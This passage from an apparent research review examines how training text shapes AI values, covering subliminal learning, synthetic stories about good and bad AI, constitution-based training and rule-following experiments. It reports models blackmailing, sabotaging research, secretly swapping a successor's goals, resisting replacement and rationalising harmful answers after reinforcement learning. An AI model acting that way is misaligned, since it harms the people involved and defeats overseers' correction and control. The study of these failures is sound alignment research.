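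The instructions given to the model mattered as well. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the standard instructions that had accompanied the numbers, the rate was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way of passing on a trait. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

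A model can also pick up a trait from readable text that seems unrelated to it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that would each cause one of eight unwanted behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. In 63% of trials in a test with 64 datasets, machine learning researchers correctly picked out a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

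A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, so many of them must have contained clues that people missed. Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for surprising datasets, so their results don't measure how often normal training data has such effects. But they also report an accidental case, in which a dataset about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

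A model's requests not to be shut down may therefore come partly from training text that never mentions shutdown. Text matching would miss that text. An influence function could give it a high score, since the formula doesn't depend on what the text means. But a researcher who saw a page of numbers ranked first would probably dismiss it as an error.

### How to test for templates

If researchers search all the training data and measure the share of an answer's tokens that match it, low overlap can rule out word-for-word copying of most of the answer, but the answer may still follow a learned template. Six of the seven sentences in the invented reply about ranking applicants for flats were boilerplate, yet a model could write all six without matching a long passage in any one document. Similarly, the large model's answers in Grosse and colleagues' study followed familiar stories in new words.

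A better search would compare patterns instead of exact words. Researchers could replace nouns such as "association" and "applicants" with blanks in both the answers and the training data, then look for matches. People reuse phrases too, so researchers would also need a baseline, such as essays that people wrote after the model's training ended. If those essays matched the training data as often as the model's answers did, the model's phrasing would be no more formulaic than people's.

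Even if researchers find a template, the model may have used it thoughtfully. In the triage case, they could trace the recommendation to let doctors overrule the software in two versions, one where overruling lowers the error rate to 2% and one where it raises the rate to 40%. They would trace the log-probability of recommending oversight minus that of recommending against it. If the same general guidelines have the most influence in both versions, and texts about comparing errors have little, the model is probably reciting. If texts about comparing errors favour oversight in the first version and count against it in the second, the error rates are more likely to be affecting the recommendation.

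Even this would be an estimate from a finished model. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between estimating which data contributed to a behaviour, explaining why it did, and showing that changing the data changes the behaviour. An influence score provides only the estimate. To establish that a model learned its stock advice from guidelines, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the guidelines, then compare their answers to the same cases.

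## Experiments that change the training text

Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models with and without guidelines on AI ethics. But several teams have run similar experiments with stories about AI systems and with documents that explain how a model should behave. Some of their models behaved much better afterwards, but it is hard to tell what they had learned.

### Stories about good and bad AI

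Tice and colleagues compared four models that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written stories, articles and papers, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in one model's documents behaved well in difficult situations, and those in the other's behaved badly.

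The test had 4,174 questions about such situations, each with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly substitute its own. The researchers generated documents about the situations in 2,671 questions and held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training.

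| Training text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus good AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AI had a large effect, which carried over to situations they did not cover. The documents about bad AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the held-out questions. The testers showed each pair of options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would choose the harmful action 50% of the time. Scores of 45% and 51% are both close to that, though a model could also average near 50% by consistently choosing the harmful action on some questions and consistently rejecting it on others.

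The model trained without AI text did better than the ordinary one. Because the filter removed most discussion of AI, including the harmless kind, this doesn't show that negative stories made the ordinary model worse, though it seems to support the worry that writing about dangerous AI makes models dangerous.

The test also measures only which of two written options the model predicts an AI assistant would choose. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for tests that would require them to act. The good option may also be easy to recognize. In the question about the successor, the harmful option involves misleading the evaluators, while the good one involves accepting a sacrifice. A model that had learned what an approved choice sounds like could pick it without considering the situation.

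Much of the difference remained after identical post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples 9%. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that including bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training to target. They trained each model only once, so this result could be chance, but it fits poorly with the idea that a model simply imitates whichever AI behaviour is most common in its training text.

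### Does the effect reach further than the questions?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to get the same effect in a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

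On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic chats, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the copies showed no consistent difference. One hypothesis from OpenAI is that documents showing either good or bad AI behavior make AI safety more prominent to the model.

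We would expect roughly this result if the documents had taught the model how to answer questions that resemble them. OpenAI notes that its 340 million tokens may have been too few. That may be right for a larger model, but Tice and colleagues got nearly as good a result by adding 500 million tokens at the very end of base training as by spreading ten times as many throughout.

Timing seems to have mattered more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reacts in the first person to the text so far and cites relevant articles of a constitution. Models with up to 3 billion parameters then chose between two actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In the larger models, comments included from the start of pretraining reduced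 risky choices by about 19 percentage points more than the same comments added only at the end. In smaller models with less training, the difference was about four points.

Late training worked for Tice and colleagues but not here, perhaps because their test questions were closer to their training documents. If so, text added late may be enough to teach a model answers on one subject but not to change what it values on other subjects. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

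Minder and colleagues also removed every example that cited a particular article from the fine-tuning conversations. The model still cited that article about 21% as often as it otherwise would have, so it must have carried these citations over from pretraining. But the researchers counted citations only on prompts where the article was relevant, so a model that cited it on every subject would also have passed.

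### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to improve how Claude acts as an agent, as in the blackmail scenario. They measured misconduct as the average over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of scenarios like those in the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction that described good values, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses the assistant still resisted every time, but it more often discussed the ethics of its choice. Training on the responses produced with the best version of the instruction reduced misconduct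 to about 3%.

The published excerpts mix reasoning with repetition of the instructions used to produce them. The best instruction described the assistant as "deeply opposed to deception", and in one of the resulting responses, an agent considering whether to falsify performance data writes that it is "explicitly opposed to deception". The same response also objects that the performance measure compares systems with very different workloads, which is a point about the case. Claude learned from both, so the fall to 3% doesn't show that the reasoning made the difference.

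Another training set consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to around 1%, about the same as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

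One conversation from this set, which Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, is about AI ethics. A security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attacks now happen faster than staff can respond, but in 2019 an automated response accidentally cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant says the problem has no easy answer and that leaders and perhaps regulators should be involved, which would fit almost any question about automation. But it also says the company should first find out what went wrong in 2019, because an unrepaired fault would do more damage under a higher limit. It suggests immediate automation for defences that are easy to reverse, and a stricter limit during heat waves.

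That is much better than the usual paragraph on human oversight, and this quality seems to have been essential. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no training. The unrevised replies were already advice about ethical dilemmas, and Claude had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution, so ethical subject matter wasn't enough. We don't know what the rewriting changed. It may have improved the arguments, or brought the wording and the recommendations closer to the constitution.

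The model's explanations also changed. In one response to the blackmail scenario after the advice training, the model considers five options. It rejects blackmail as a misuse of private information, then decides against complaining that the wipe is rushed, because the chief executive has endorsed the decision and the security team knows about it. Both facts come from the emails and bear on whether the decision is legitimate. This is only one selected response, but it reads more like reasoning than earlier responses in which the model called blackmail a grey area and went ahead with it.

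### Knowing the constitution and living by it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting a reasonable boundary.

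A model might learn to recite the constitution perfectly without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers gave each experimental model three tests: factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about values and beliefs, and the blackmail scenario. The models that recalled more facts also did better on the other two tests. Memorisation alone would not necessarily produce this pattern, so the researchers concluded that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

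Differences in the amount of training could explain this correlation. Another reason for caution is that reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of facts about their constitution without improving their scores on open-ended questions about their values, a result the researchers say they don't understand.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar result from an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. The first models could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The behaviour improved only in later versions, after the team reworked the training text.

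Anthropic's models also kept the gap between their answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", even after fine-tuning on conversations with high-quality answers based on the constitution. A model could have learned either answer from text, so the gap doesn't show that the answer about Claude is recited and the other is sincere. Claude Opus 4.5 had the gap too, and it never blackmailed anyone in the test, so the gap doesn't prevent good behaviour in that scenario.

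### Identical conversations, different documents

In the cheese experiment, the value a model learned from identical conversations seemed to depend on which documents Li and colleagues used. They want a model to learn "the right thing for the right reasons".

They then tried the method on agents that discover they may be replaced. Their model specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model should distrust the thought that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents about this specification, then on simple conversations that followed it. Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B.

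Both this study and *Teaching Claude Why* come from Anthropic, which uses such methods in its products. Li and Wichers were Anthropic fellows, their three co-authors work at the company, and Kutasov helped write both papers. An outside check is therefore valuable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which retested the models that Li and colleagues had released.

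| Rate of harmful actions | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, retest | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with written reasoning only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The main result held up well when Baines and colleagues trained their own versions and got 6% and 11%. But the documents mattered far less for Qwen3 than for the other model. In Qwen3, conversations with written reasoning produced most of the reduction on their own, and adding the documents removed only about three more percentage points in the retest. Li and colleagues also found that with enough of these conversations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents.

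The cheese result was less robust. It has two possible explanations, because documents that praise American things could make a model more pro-American even if it never saw the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues wanted to know whether the documents also changed what the model learned from the conversations. For a value T, they calculated

T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

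Suppose a model takes the pro-American side 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 35% after only the conversations, 60% after only the documents and 75% after both. The documents add 30 percentage points on their own and 40 when the conversations follow, so combining the two adds 10 points beyond their separate effects (75 − 35 − 60 + 30 = 10).

Baines and colleagues calculated this for both values in six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama, the family used in the original experiment, had the largest effect for American things (16 points) and none for affordability. They could only approximate the original method and trained each version once. Still, part of the original effect probably has a simpler explanation: the model adopts an attitude that its documents repeat. Li and colleagues found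 that documents and conversations together worked better than documents alone, so the combination probably matters in some models.

### Rules with and without explanations

If models learn from reasons, an explained rule should work better than a bare one. Li and colleagues tested this with their bare, detailed and explained specifications, which shared five core rules. The detailed and explained versions were about the same length.

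Both longer versions reduced harmful actions. The explanations had a clearer advantage against policy misuse, in which a model twists a rule to excuse breaking it. Qwen3 showed the same order as Qwen2.5, with rates of 6% for bare rules, 2% for detailed rules and 0% for explained ones. A model that only recited its rules could quote them in support of anything, so this is some evidence that explanations help a model apply a rule as intended. However, the Qwen3 rate was already low with bare rules, and the specification's warnings about self-serving arguments nearly list the excuses that the test invites.

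Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) got a different result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. One version of the rules gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other four rules from a rule to be pro-American. When asked to explain its choices, the model trained on the third version talked about American interests.

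The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. By 120 steps, this difference had disappeared. The version of the rules made little difference, and a model whose rules did not mention harm resisted the reinforcement learning for about as long.

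In the reasoning before their harmful answers, the trained models argued in 92% of cases that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in only 34% of cases and often gave no justification. So the trained models still brought up their rules, but they fitted their arguments to answers that the reward had already determined.

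This looks like reasoning because it draws a conclusion from a rule and a fact about the case. A tester could ask the same model for help with a large weapon. If the model produces another excuse, the shiv's size did not determine its first answer.

Khursheed and colleagues showed that giving a reason for a rule doesn't necessarily protect it, but the reason they gave was a poor one. In the third version of their rules, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That is little reason to refuse to help with a crime that nobody could trace back to the model. Li and colleagues instead explained the rules themselves. Their test was also easier, because they never rewarded their models for breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues trained a single small model, once for each version of the rules.

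### Principles or a better script?

The successes may mean that the models learned principles and now reason from them in new situations, or that they learned a better script, in which an AI that finds compromising emails thinks about integrity and leaves them alone. Such a script can guide actions as well as words, so good behaviour is compatible with either explanation.

The advice conversations are the best evidence that the models learned principles. No agent in them has to resist a temptation, so a model could not have copied its behaviour in the blackmail test directly from them. The stories about calm and kind AI had a similar effect. The scenarios that resembled the test did not work better per token, as they should have if the models had only matched new situations to old ones.

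However, the models could have learned a character instead of principles. A model that has read thousands of replies by a thoughtful, law-abiding adviser can predict what such a person would do with Kyle's emails, perhaps even if it could not explain why blackmail is wrong. Learning a character would be more flexible than learning a script for particular scenes, but the model would still rely on familiar examples of how such characters act. Kutasov and colleagues explain the stories in a similar way, since they wanted to change the model's expectations about how an AI behaves.

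Another experiment by Baines and colleagues supports the view that models recite a script. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and a Charter with rules for choosing the crew for each job regardless of cost. They trained models on documents about the whole Charter, then on examples that demonstrated five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five perfectly, but so did models that had never seen the documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions.

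The Charter's clauses are fairly arbitrary, though. One gives the job to the crew with the fewest jobs that year, and another breaks ties by registry number. Nobody could work out the tie-breaking rule from a general commitment to fairness, so a model that understood the Charter's purpose would still need to remember it. Moral principles may carry over better because they support one another.

Baines and colleagues also tested the effect of later training that conflicts with the Charter. They trained a model on the Charter documents and then on 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the Charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew over the Charter's choice, the model followed the Charter 13% of the time.

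They describe the Charter motivation as brittle, which is fair from a developer's point of view. But the change doesn't show that the model had learned the Charter superficially. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 conflicting examples gave any information about which one was wanted. Suppose that, in such cases, a dispatcher who follows the Charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake one time in ten, and one who wants profit picks it nine times in ten. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds in favor of the profit motive by nine. Three multiply them by 729, so a careful reasoner would have changed its mind well before the 164th.

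The model's later statements are harder to reconcile with careful reasoning. It described and endorsed the Charter about as often as before, and when asked, it still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, another model discussed the Charter in its chain of thought, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Developers who only asked these models about their values would not have noticed anything wrong.

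Training on synthetic text can also teach a model habits without the judgment to apply them. When Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests, Gemini learned to ask every time, even about 1 + 1. Each training example was sensible, but together they reinforced asking more than judging when to ask. Later versions often opened with emotional validation, which was common in the training replies. Filtering out such replies reduced these openings from 26% to 20% of answers. The model still resisted a simulated patient's delusions equally well, and much better than before the training. The stock openings and the good behaviour were at least partly separate, so a formulaic opening doesn't show that the rest of the answer is formulaic.

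These experiments give limited support to the claim that training on reasons generalises better than training on behaviour. Examples that discuss ethics, and documents that explain rules, have improved behaviour in situations unlike the training text more than examples of behaviour alone did. The evidence comes mostly from a few scenarios about self-preservation and sabotage, and the advantage can disappear when later training rewards something else. It is still unclear whether the models reason from principles, partly because the tests count only harmful actions, so a model that had learned never to resist its replacement, whoever ordered it, would get a perfect score.

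An altered version of the blackmail scenario could test what the model learned from its advice training. After that training, the model accepted the wipe because the company's leaders had approved it. Suppose the emails showed instead that the chief executive had forbidden the wipe and that Kyle was going ahead in secret. Blackmail would still be wrong, but a model that cared about legitimate decisions should now warn the chief executive, while one that had learned only to accept its own replacement would let Kyle carry on.
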